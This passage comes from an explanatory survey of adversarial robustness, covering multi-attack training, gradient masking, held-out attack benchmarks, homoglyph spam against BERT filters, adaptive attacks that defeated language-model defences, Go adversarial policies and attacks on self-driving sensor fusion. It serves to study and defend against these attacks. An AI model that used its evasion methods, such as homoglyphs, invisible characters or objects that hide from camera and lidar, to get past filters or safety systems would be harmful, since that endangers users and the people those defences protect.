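The results for mixed attacks roughly matched the theory. Combining L∞ changes with rotations and translations reduced the joint model's accuracy from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent on MNIST. Combining L∞ and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy only from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent.

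### Gradient masking

The largest shortfall came on MNIST, the easier dataset, which consists of handwritten digits. Models trained separately against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks reached accuracies of 91.1, 78.5 and 71.8 per cent against those attacks, but the best model trained on all three reached only 52.4 per cent when the attacker could choose among them. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of the gap to *gradient masking*, in which small changes to the input don't alter the loss. An attack that relies on the gradient then has no direction to follow, even though successful attacks exist.

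The weakness of a digit classifier trained against L∞ attacks has been traced to its first layer. Digit images are mostly black background, with pixel values of 0, and the L∞ attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3. The model had learned filters that respond only to values above 0.3, so this attacker could never activate them by changing the background. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a few pixels well above 0.3, but the filter's output is flat at 0, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to change.

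Attacks that ignore gradients and simply try changes, watching the model's answers, don't have this difficulty. The L∞ model's accuracy depended heavily on which kind of attack the tester used:

| Attack on the L∞ model | Follows gradients | Ignores gradients |
|---|---|---|
| L1, budget 10 | 66.9% | 15.0% |
| L2, budget 2 | 78.1% | 14.0% |

A tester who used only the first kind of attack would have concluded that L∞ training also protected against L1 and L2. Under all the attacks combined, the L∞-trained model scored 12.1 per cent against L1, slightly below the 12.4 per cent of a model without adversarial training. The German test of an early Naxos receiver in 1943 misled its users in the same way.

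Masking also affects training, because adversarial training relies on gradient-based attacks. The jointly trained models learned the same threshold filters, which kept their training loss low without making them resist L1 and L2 changes. Under the gradient-based L2 attack, the model trained only on L2 attacks scored 74.7 per cent, lower than the L∞ model. When Tramèr and Boneh used every L2 attack they had, the L2 model still scored 71.8 per cent, while the L∞ model scored 11.3 per cent.

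### Theory since 2025

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) extends the conflict between resisting different kinds of attack to colour changes. It starts from the fact that a small L2 change of size ε can raise the loss by roughly ε times the length of the gradient, so a model needs a short gradient to resist such changes. A colour change moves the picture only in certain directions, such as making all the reds brighter together, so a model needs a gradient with no component in those directions to resist it. But the model must also respond to some direction u that separates the classes. If u lies partly along the colour directions, the model has to respond more strongly to the rest of u, which requires a longer gradient.

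Suppose u has length 1, with a component of 0.6 along the colour directions and 0.8 at right angles to them, and the model needs a response of 1 along u. A gradient of length 1 is enough if colour doesn't matter. If the model must ignore colour completely, the shortest possible gradient has length

1 / 0.8 = 1.25,

so small L2 changes raise the loss by 25 per cent more. This argument doesn't need Tramèr and Boneh's artificial distribution, but it proves less. It covers only small changes, assumes that u overlaps with the colour directions, and shows an added cost where Theorem 1 shows an impossibility.

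Training a classifier against several kinds of attack at once can still leave it very weak against one of them. Xie and colleagues tested two existing methods of such joint training on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. One kept 25.5 per cent accuracy under L∞ attacks but only 2.9 per cent under a colour attack, while the other kept 4.7 per cent under L∞ attacks and 30.3 per cent under the colour attack. Training on one kind of attack may also help against a second kind, even when training on the second weakens resistance to the first. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment on a CIFAR-10 model that already resisted L∞ attacks. Further training on L1, L2 or L∞ attacks tended to help against "semantic" changes, which include natural corruptions of the picture, but training on most semantic changes tended to weaken resistance to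 L1, L2 and L∞ attacks.

Other results suggest that the conflict is weaker when budgets are small. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors on unaltered inputs. If the model is flexible enough and the data vary smoothly, the two classifiers' class boundaries differ by at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the budget, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. This holds for any one norm, including L1 and L∞. At small enough budgets, the best classifiers against L1 and L∞ changes must therefore both be close to the Bayes classifier, and so to each other.

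That agrees with the example above, where the conflict vanished at lower budgets. But the constant for a smooth boundary includes a factor equal to the number of features, so with 10,000 features the guarantee may be useful only at tiny budgets. The proof also treats one norm at a time and doesn't bound the error against an attacker who can choose between norms.

More training data may further reduce the accuracy lost by training against several types of attack. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), training against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together lowered accuracy under attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but adding examples or strengthening the signal reduced the error. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved that robust learning needs the same number of examples in the worst case as ordinary learning,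 up to a constant factor. This holds for any set of permitted changes to the input, including a union of several types. Their method trains many models on random subsets of the data and combines the models' answers by vote.

With enough training examples, a classifier's error under attack approaches the lowest that any classifier in the chosen family can achieve. In Tramèr and Boneh's example, that minimum is at least one half, so even unlimited data would produce a classifier no better than guessing. The developers must also specify the attacker's permitted changes in advance, and the guarantee does not cover any they leave out.

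## Tests of learned systems on attacks they were not trained against

Developers can estimate how a classifier would handle attacks it was not trained on by training it on one set of attacks and testing it on another. The second set stands in for whatever an attacker might try next. The result depends on how much the test attacks differ from the training attacks, how strong they are, and how the tester combines the scores.

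### Strengths and scores

Testing an attack at only one strength can give misleading results. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained against L2 changes that seemed to resist warped pictures when the warping was slight. Stronger warping showed that its L2 training had not carried over. An attack that leaves a picture unrecognisable fools any classifier, so it reveals nothing about a particular one. A tester therefore needs a range of strengths between these extremes.

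The choice of score matters as much. Suppose a tester uses two held-out attacks on 100 pictures, and each attack fools the classifier on 30 of them. The average accuracy is 70 per cent. An attacker who can choose the better attack for each picture will fool the classifier on 30 pictures if both attacks work on the same ones, and on 60 if they work on different ones. The worst-case accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. For attacks with accuracies a₁ to aₙ, the limits are

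1 − Σ(1 − aᵢ) ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ the smallest aᵢ,

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. To find out where the true figure lies, the tester has to compare results picture by picture. For Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 model, the lower limit was 28.2 per cent but the true figure was 61.1, so the L∞ and L1 attacks mostly succeeded on the same pictures.

### ImageNet-UA

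Kang and colleagues built one of the early tests of this kind, ImageNet-UA, for models that sort photographs into 100 classes. It allows developers to train against L∞ and L2 attacks and reserves six others for testing:

- L1 changes.
- Elastic warping, which shifts parts of the picture by different amounts.
- JPEG changes, which alter the numbers that describe a compressed picture instead of the pixels.
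- Fog.
- Snow.
- Gabor noise, a pattern of small stripes.

A program optimises each attack against the classifier. For snow, it adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and a light snowfall chosen this way exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

The test measures each attack A at six strengths and computes a score called UAR, for unforeseen adversarial robustness:

UAR(A) = 100 × (Acc₁ + … + Acc₆) / (ATA₁ + … + ATA₆)

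Acc₁ is the model's accuracy under attack A at the first strength, and so on. ATA₁ is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached at that strength by training a standard network specifically against A. If a model's six accuracies add up to 260 per cent and those of the specialist networks add up to 390, its UAR is 67. A score of 100 means the model does as well as the specialists, which may still make many errors. The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six held-out attacks.

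Kang and colleagues trained 48 models against eight attacks, the six above plus L∞ and L2, at various strengths. These are the results for L∞ training:

| Strength of L∞ training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | UAR against L∞ | mUAR, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
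| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to strength 4, training against L∞ changes also improved resistance to the unseen attacks. Between 4 and 32, the L∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1 while the score on unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Developers who tested only against L∞ attacks would have chosen the model trained at strength 16, which scored about 11 per cent lower on unseen attacks than the model trained at strength 4.

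Some of the fall between strengths 4 and 32 may reflect a worse classifier, because accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, by about 16 per cent. This can't explain all of it, because the model with the strongest L2 training had even lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, 68.3 per cent, and still had an mUAR of 50.5.

Among models trained against a single attack, those trained on L2 had the highest mUAR, 50.7. L2 training helped against warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like small L2 changes, but did little against fog. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice as much compute and raised the score only to 50.9. For each of the six attacks, at least one model in the study scored above 80, so the best general training still fell far short of training on the attack being tested.

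Developers can also raise mUAR without training on adversarial examples. AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of altered copies of each picture, raised the mUAR of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion pictures raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. Both gains are much smaller than the gain from L2 training.

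Because mUAR is an average, it can hide a complete failure. A model that scores 60 on five attacks and zero on the sixth has an mUAR of 50, but an attacker who finds the sixth will use only that one. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) therefore also reports the worst case. It tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack, including rotations and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. The models had made progress on average, but against the worst attack every one did worse than random guessing, which is possible because an attacker pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer. Worst-case scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, because they depend heavily on the strongest setting in the test, and adding attacks can lower them but never raise them.

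### Spam messages with look-alike letters

Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested nine ways of altering a text message. Six are visible to a careful reader: putting a space inside a word, inserting, deleting or swapping letters, replacing a letter with a similar character such as 0 for o, and replacing a whole word with a related one. The other three leave the message looking the same. A spammer can add invisible characters, store the text in a different order from how it is displayed, or use homoglyphs, which are letters from another alphabet that look identical, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a".

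They trained three versions of BERT, a language model that developers often use to classify text. One saw only ordinary messages, and another also trained on all nine alterations. The third trained on just two, inserted letters and invisible characters, which left seven for a held-out test. The table gives the percentage of altered spam that each version recognised:

| Held-out alteration | Trained on none | Trained on two | Trained on all nine | Gap between the last two |
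|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space in a word | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| Similar character (0 for o) | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | −0.3 |
| Related word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | −0.3 |
| Reordered text | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that protection carries over within a family of alterations but not reliably beyond it. The five visible alterations, which they put in the same family as inserted letters, left gaps of at most 2.3 points, while homoglyphs left a gap of 19.8 points.

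The gaps alone exaggerate the contrast. The visible alterations left small gaps partly because the untrained model already handled them well. Training on two alterations raised recognition of homoglyph messages by 38.4 of a possible 58.2 points, or about two thirds. The same training raised recognition of messages with a space inside a word by 2.3 of a possible 4.6 points, or half. Some differences are also tiny, since the test used 300 spam messages and 0.3 points is about one message.

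A spammer, however, cares about how many messages get through. About one in five homoglyph messages got past the model trained on two alterations, compared with one in 28 messages with an added space. Much of the protection had carried over to homoglyphs, but they were still easily the best choice for an attacker.

It is hard to tell in advance which alterations belong to the same family. A Cyrillic "а" and a zero in place of an o look like the same trick to a reader. A computer stores the Cyrillic letter under a different code from the Latin one, and Salman and colleagues think this explains why the training didn't carry over well. But invisible characters also work by changing the stored codes, and training on them did not close the gap. Reordered text, which the study groups with homoglyphs, left a gap of only 4 points. If testers draw the boundaries of a family after seeing which attacks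 succeed, they can't use the claim that protection stops at the edge of the family to predict anything. The same problem arises when someone defines a jammer's channel after the attack.

Some alterations are corrupted before they reach the recipient. Salman and colleagues sent ten messages of each invisible type to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both ordinary SMS and RCS, a newer messaging standard. Homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted the codes that reorder text, so the reordering attack fails on that equipment whatever the filter does. Three commercial spam-filtering apps recognised 79 to 90 per cent of the original messages, but only 40 to 43 per cent of those with homoglyphs.

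As a partial remedy, the study combined three different classifiers, including the BERT trained on two alterations, and flagged a message if any of them classified it as spam. This raised recognition of homoglyph messages from 79.7 to 88.6 per cent but produced more false alarms. If 50 of every 1,000 messages are spam, the combination flags nearly all 50 and about 28 legitimate messages, while the BERT trained on all nine alterations flags 49 spam messages and about 8 legitimate ones. That BERT also recognised 99.5 per cent of homoglyph messages, so training works much better for alterations developers already know about, and the combination is worth its extra false alarms only for those they have not thought of.

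### Attacks designed for the defence

Salman and colleagues generated their test messages before retraining the filter. A spammer who could query the retrained filter would instead keep altering a message until one version got through. That would be an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

In a held-out test, the tester fixes the attacks in advance and measures how many fail. An adaptive attacker examines the finished defence and searches for any attack that works, whether on a new channel or on one the developers trained against. The attacker may also need to change search methods, since a model with gradient masking can stop one method while remaining vulnerable to another. A defence can therefore stop every attack in a large held-out test and still fail against an attacker who tries something slightly different.

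This has happened with language models too. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated 12 recent defences, most of which had originally appeared to stop nearly all attacks.

### A detector that carried over to unseen attacks

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, report much better results on unseen attacks. Their system is designed to detect altered pictures so that the user can reject them, rather than to label them correctly.

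The detector compares two descriptions of each picture. The first is the features that an ordinary classifier computes, which place pictures of the same class close together. The second comes from rounding every pixel value to a nearby prime number. For example, a value of 0.38 is treated as 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit for that pixel determines whether it becomes 0.37 or 0.41. This rounding scatters pictures largely regardless of class.

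An adversarial change moves a picture towards the wrong class in the first description, but not in the same way in the second. The detector compares which other pictures lie nearby in each description and summarises the mismatch in six numbers. A small classifier, trained on clean and altered pictures, then uses these numbers to decide whether to flag the picture.

For the held-out test, Kaul and colleagues trained the detector on two attacks that follow the gradient and limit the change to each pixel. They then tested it on four others and compared it with existing detectors. The best of these was feature squeezing, which checks whether smoothing a picture changes the classifier's answer. The figures are the percentage of pictures, clean or altered, that each detector judged correctly:

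| Unseen attack | What the attacker does | New detector | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Finds the smallest change that works | 97.5 | 90 |
| Square | Tries random changes within a limit | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Spatial | Rotates and shifts the picture | 95.5 | 92.5 |
| Patch | Covers a small area with a pattern | 95 | 89.5 |

Some of these attacks are newer to the detector than others. Square uses the same limits on pixel changes as one of the training attacks but searches differently for a change that works, so by the definition of a channel used for classifiers, it is a different attack on the same channel. Carlini–Wagner also makes small changes, though it measures their size differently. Rotations and patches are clear changes of channel, and the detector judged about 95 per cent of those pictures correctly. This is strong evidence that protection can carry over to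 a new channel, especially as Tramèr and Boneh's L∞ training had barely helped a classifier against rotations.

Detection may be the easier task, however. Rotating a picture can leave blank corners, as it did in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, and a detector might be responding to those. A tester could check this by rotating pictures without trying to fool the classifier and counting how many the detector flags.

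The detector also raised false alarms. If the tests used equal numbers of clean and altered pictures, as they apparently did, it wrongly flagged 5 to 11 per cent of the clean ones, depending on the test. As with malware, most alerts would then be false wherever attacks are rare. If one picture in 1,000 were altered, only one alert in 51 would be real at the lower false-alarm rate, and one in 113 at the higher.

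The detector is weaker against Gaussian blur. In the main experiments it caught 73 per cent of pictures altered this way, compared with more than 94 per cent for each of the other 12 attacks. Kaul and colleagues explain that blur distorts both descriptions in a similar way, which leaves less of a mismatch to detect. An attacker who knew this would have reason to try blur first. The detector's mathematical guarantees do not remove the problem, because they depend on assumptions about how strongly the classifier's features respond to a change.

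Kaul and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which the spam study did not. They assumed an attacker who knows how the detector works but not the secret bits. The attacker searches for a picture that fools the classifier while keeping both descriptions close to those of the original, averaged over many guesses at the secret bits. Under these attacks, the detector's accuracy fell to between 84 and 90 per cent on three collections of pictures.

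The loss is larger than it sounds, because accuracy also counts clean pictures. If half the pictures are clean and the detector passes 98 per cent of them, an accuracy of 84 per cent means it catches only 70 per cent of the attacks. An attacker who can try repeatedly would soon get one through. The result also depends on keeping the bits secret. That is a reasonable requirement, because a defender can change a secret more easily than a design, but the figures don't cover an attacker who has obtained the bits.

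The defenders designed these adaptive attacks themselves, and outsiders may find better ones. Kaul and colleagues also found that average accuracy fell from 94 to 62 per cent when they rounded to evenly spaced values instead of prime numbers, a result that needs an independent check. It is unclear why the choice of rounding matters so much, and until someone explains it, it will be hard to predict which other changes to a picture would defeat the detector.

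### Go programs and newly trained opponents

Go allows a cleaner test of adaptive attacks, because the rules define what an attacker may do and who wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The trained opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

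In the most effective method, the cyclic attack, the opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo mistakenly plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Finding this weakness took a great deal of computing, but expert human players could then learn the method and use it without a computer, much as terrorists can copy a new method with less effort than it took to develop.

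Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first trained the Go program KataGo on positions hand-built to illustrate the weakness. The second alternated between training new attackers and retraining KataGo to beat them. The third used a different kind of neural network. Some of the defended programs could beat already known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all the defended programs.

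Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were still cyclic, though they set up and surrounded the ring in a different way, so they were not clearly another channel switch. Both sides could make any legal move throughout, so the opponent never went outside the range of permitted attacks. In the terms used for adversarial training, the set S already contained every possible attack, but training had covered only part of it.

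This failure differs from the homoglyph one, where the developers had left an entire type of alteration out of training and could fix the problem by adding it. Adding more examples of cyclic attacks helped KataGo against those examples, but apparently did not teach it to judge rings correctly in general.

The Go results also make the spam study less reassuring. The retrained spam filter's protection carried over almost completely to related alterations, but the attackers in that study did not respond to the retraining. When attackers in Go responded to the defences, they found new versions of an attack that the defenders already knew well. The gap of 2.3 points on fixed messages is therefore a poor estimate of what a spammer could achieve by testing new messages against the filter.

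## Defences that do not depend on one channel

A defender who can't predict the next channel can target something every version of the attack needs, watch several channels at once, train the defence on many kinds of attack, or update it soon after each switch.

### What the attacker can't give up

A drone crew can replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, but the drone still has to reach the truck it is attacking. Nets and gun turrets act on the drone itself when it arrives, so they work the same way whether an operator steers it by radio, by cable or not at all.

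A defender can find such a requirement by asking what the attacker would lose by evading the defence. Evading a jammer means giving up the crew's radio. Evading a microphone would mean giving up motors and propellers, or making them much quieter. Evading a net means not hitting the target behind it, which defeats the purpose of the flight. In the earlier payoff example, a barrier that stopped half of all attacks on both channels would prevent 40 successes in 100 attacks, while the much stronger defence of channel A alone prevented 20.

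A spammer can swap Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, but the recipient must still be able to read the message. A filter could therefore draw the message as a phone would display it and recognise the letters from the image. It would then treat the Cyrillic letters as Latin ones, and invisible characters would disappear. This takes more computing per message, and it doesn't help when a spammer replaces an o with a zero, because the zero still appears in the image. Spammers could also start attacking the program that recognises the letters.

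Physical defences usually have a much shorter range. Suppose a jammer disrupts radio drones within 3 km and a gun can hit any drone within 300 m. Protecting a 30 km road takes

30 / 6 = 5 jammers, or 30 / 0.6 = 50 guns.

Protecting an area takes even more guns, about 100 times as many as jammers, because the area each device covers grows with the square of its range. Most defenders will protect a few valuable places and leave the rest open, so the attacker may change target instead of channel.

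A gun also deals with one drone at a time, whereas a jammer affects every radio-controlled drone in range at once. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the last 300 m in about 11 seconds. If the gun needs five seconds for each drone, it can stop two that arrive together, but a third gets through. Crews facing guns therefore have reason to send more drones at once. This is saturation, not a channel switch, and the defender can respond by adding more guns.

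A defence can safely rely on something the attacker needs only if the attacker's goal depends on it, not just the current method. A gun that protects a truck from drones can't stop a drone that drops a grenade from above the gun's range, and artillery can hit the truck without any drone. A locked cockpit door stops a hijacker whether his gun is metal or plastic, but it doesn't stop a pilot who is the attacker, and a group that only wants hostages can take them somewhere else.

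The physical argument for these defences is stronger than the field evidence, because the accounts of Ukraine's gun turret and gun teams include no hit rate against fibre-optic drones.

### Combining two detectors

*Sensor fusion* means combining measurements from several channels into one judgement. Suppose two detectors work on different channels, and each detects 90 per cent of attackers and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of checks when nobody is there. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

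If the system raises the alarm when either detector responds, it misses an attacker only when both do:

detection = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%

false alarms = 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 4%

If it requires both detectors to respond,

detection = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

false alarms = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

Now the attacker disappears from one channel. The detector there responds only when it would have raised a false alarm anyway.

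| Rule | Detection | False alarms | Detection after the attacker leaves one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 99% | 4% | 90% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.04% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 0.12% | 81% |

The 2 per cent in the second row comes from coincidental false alarms, so a system that requires both detectors to trigger effectively cannot detect attackers after the switch. It may look better in ordinary use, because in 10,000 checks with nobody there it raises four false alarms, while the either-detector rule raises about 400. A defender who tunes a system to reduce false alarms can therefore make it more vulnerable to a switch without noticing. Adding a third detector is a compromise that keeps false alarms rare and still detects 81 per cent of attackers who leave one channel, but only about 4 per cent of those who leave two.

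This assumes that the attacker wants to hide. An attacker may instead want a car to brake for an obstacle that isn't there. That requires fooling only one sensor if either can raise the alarm, but both if the system requires them to agree. Before choosing a rule, the defender has to decide whether a missed obstacle or a false alarm would do more harm.

### When the errors are not independent

The 99 per cent depends on the two detectors missing different attackers. If both miss the same 10 per cent, perhaps because fog affects them both, the either-detector rule detects only 90 per cent, and the second detector adds false alarms but no protection. An attacker can do more damage than fog by finding a method that defeats both detectors, because their 90 per cent detection rates would no longer apply.

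Researchers have studied such defences most closely in self-driving cars, which combine cameras with radar or with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies, published from 2019 to 2025, of attacks on these cars' perception. Most of the studies attacked a single sensor, and only a few examined how the car combines data from several. Khan and colleagues argue that this combining step becomes a new dependency that an attacker can target. In a simulation, they sent coordinated false signals to two sensors, and the system reported a nonexistent obstacle with high confidence.

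The oldest clear demonstration, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), concerns hiding an obstacle. It tests the assumption that an attacker can't defeat every sensor at once. A sticker changes an object's colour, which affects a camera but hardly affects lidar. Changing its shape affects both, so one altered object can mislead both sensors without synchronising two attacks.

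Researchers tested three types of altered object in 100 recorded driving scenes each, against the fusion software of two open-source driving systems. The objects escaped detection more than 90 per cent of the time. In a driving simulator, a car running one of the systems hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal cone. A real lidar failed to detect a physical copy in 107 of 108 frames. In a small-scale test with both a camera and a lidar, objects escaped detection in 85 to 90 per cent of positions.

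Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the fusion software in full. Needing that knowledge makes the attack harder, but it is not always necessary, because objects designed against one fusion program still fooled another about 75 per cent of the time. A separate emergency brake using radar or ultrasound might also stop the car, but it would be an imperfect backup. The paper cites a study in which the emergency brakes on popular models failed to prevent 60 per cent of crashes.

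Newer systems also combine measurements over time. Some add nine or ten earlier lidar sweeps to the current one, so an object missed in the current sweep may still show up in earlier ones. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) inserted an altered traffic cone into recorded camera and lidar data, including the earlier frames, and report that it suppressed detection in three systems. Past frames provide little independent evidence because they show the same object. The attack again assumed full knowledge of each detector and used a cone optimised separately for each one.

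Visible and infrared cameras are less independent than they seem. A surface's colour affects how much sunlight it absorbs, and so how warm it gets. *CDUPatch* (2025) exploits such a link and reports that a single patch can fool combined visible-infrared detectors in different scenes. Fusion networks also rely on the visible object and its heat appearing in the same place. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack that disrupts this matching by moving the infrared evidence away from the visible target.

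Adding a channel still makes the attacker's work harder. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that an attacker can't directly reuse visible-light patterns in infrared, because an infrared camera records emitted heat rather than reflected light. An attack on both must work within the physical limits of each. Defenders gain most from channels that share few physical causes, such as sound and radar, and least from two sensors that respond to the same surface.

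### Fusion that relies on one sensor

A learned fusion network learns during training how much weight to give each sensor, rather than following an either-or-both rule, and it may come to rely mainly on one. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five camera-radar systems. They attacked one sensor at a time, using eight attacks on the camera images, mostly kinds of blur, and three on the radar data.

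The camera attacks badly degraded both object detection and distance estimates, even at moderate strength. The radar attacks had smaller effects, especially on object detection. Zhou and colleagues explain that the networks depend heavily on the camera's dense detail, while they filter the sparse radar points and give them less weight. An intact radar therefore did not compensate for the attacked camera.

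Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because a camera supplies more detail than radar and any system that loses it should perform worse. The useful comparison would be with a good radar-only system. If the fused system performs worse than that under a camera attack, it would do better by ignoring the corrupted images.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that designers estimate each sensor's reliability, check whether the sensors agree, and let the system fall back on the healthy one. However, Khan and colleagues describe "frustum attacks", which are harder to detect because they keep the camera and lidar evidence consistent. Designers also have to decide how the car should respond when its sensors disagree. If it stops every time, an attacker can stop it by disturbing a single sensor.

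### Training on many attacks

Developers can protect an image classifier against a wider range of attacks by training it on several kinds. For each picture, they can use the most damaging attack, as in Tramèr and Boneh's "max" method, or use every attack and average the losses.

The two methods can favour different models because an average can hide a weak point. A model that keeps 80 per cent accuracy under attack A and 20 per cent under attack B has a higher average than one that keeps 48 per cent under each, but it does much worse against an attacker who chooses B.

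Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, using L2 changes, L∞ changes, slight warping and recolouring. They also tried a cheaper method that picks one attack at random for each batch of pictures. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Method | Unaltered pictures | Average over the attacks | Worst attack on each picture | Training hours |
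|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attack | 84.3 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| Average of all attacks | 87.8 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |

The three methods are practically equal on average. Training on the worst attack is about 7 points better against an attacker who chooses the attack, but 2 to 3.5 points worse on unaltered pictures. There is little reason to train on the average here, because random selection gives the same protection in a quarter of the time. The training times run only up to each model's best point, so the exact ratios partly depend on when each model reached it.

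Generating every attack for every picture makes the amount of computation grow in proportion to the number of attacks. The bandit method, which first appeared in November 2025, is meant to avoid this by training on one attack at each step. It is named after the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, where each machine corresponds to an attack. The program favours attacks that have recently reduced the model's errors, including its errors on other attacks, and adds a bonus for attacks it has rarely used.

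*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* reports tests with 21 attacks. Further training an existing model took about 40 minutes with the bandit method and 13 hours with averaging over all the attacks. On CIFAR-10, weighted average accuracy under attack rose from 33.5 per cent to 51.8 per cent with the bandit method and to 51.5 per cent with averaging.

Most of the time saved comes from using one attack at a time, rather than from how that attack is chosen. Random selection also took 40 minutes and reached 51.4 per cent, which is too close to the bandit method's score to be a reliable difference, given the variation between repeated runs. On photographs of house numbers, the bandit method did better, scoring 57.8 per cent against 55.9 for random selection. The main results don't include a worst-case score, so they don't show how the model would fare against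 an attacker who picks its weakest point. Adding more kinds of attack also slightly reduced resistance to the L1, L2 and L∞ changes.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train a separate copy of the network on each task and regularly merge the copies. On CIFAR-10, the merged model kept 46.2 per cent accuracy under L∞ attacks and 65.1 per cent under L2. The mean of the two, which they call "union" robustness, was 55.7 per cent, compared with 52.5 for the best rival. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gain over ordinary adversarial training was only about 1 point.

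"Union" usually means the worst case, where the attacker chooses between the two attacks, and the models might rank differently on that measure. The merged model's accuracy against such an attacker can be at most 46.2 per cent. One rival had a lower mean but kept 48.3 per cent under L∞ and 55.6 per cent under L2, so its upper limit is about 2 points higher. A defender would need to know each model's worst-case accuracy, but these figures aren't enough to determine which model's is better.

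None of these methods guarantees protection against an attack that the developers left out. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that, on a benchmark with a wide range of attacks, the best defence kept only 3.3 per cent accuracy against the attack that was most effective against it.

### Updating after a switch

That result led Dai and colleagues to argue that developers should plan for recovery as well as resistance. They call one version of this goal *continual adaptive robustness*. The defender learns of new attacks over time and has a grace period, Δt, to respond to each:

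- During the grace period, the model's error must stay below a limit δ_unknown.
- Once the period is over, the error must stay below a stricter limit, δ_known, against every attack the defender knows about.

The definition asks for some protection before the update, a quick update, and no loss of protection against older attacks.

A timeline with invented dates shows why speed has to be measured against the attacker's:

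| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker switches channel |
| 10 | The defender notices |
| 14 | Engineers finish an update |
| 20 | The update reaches every user |
| 30 | The attacker switches again |

The response takes R = 20 days and the attacker switches every S = 30 days, so the updated defence covers the current channel for

1 − R/S = 1 − 20/30 = 33%

of the time. If the attacker switches every 15 days, the share is zero, because each update arrives after the attacker has moved on. Cutting the response to five days would raise it to 83 per cent against the slower attacker and 67 per cent against the faster one.

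Faster training shortens only part of the response. In the 2025 experiments by Dai and colleagues, updating a model for one new attack took about three hours, while training a new one on the worst of all four attacks took 61 hours. Saving those 58 hours would cut the timeline's 20 days to about 17.6. The defender would gain more by noticing sooner, as U-boat Command would have in 1943. For radar warning receivers, recording a new emitter and distributing the library entry add further delays.

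An update can also undo older protection. In the same experiments, a model trained on L2 attacks kept 69.7 per cent accuracy against them. After further training on warping alone, that accuracy fell to 45.5 per cent. When the next update covered only L∞ changes, accuracy under warping fell from 54.5 to 11.2 per cent. An attacker who noticed could return to warping with little effort, because the method already exists.

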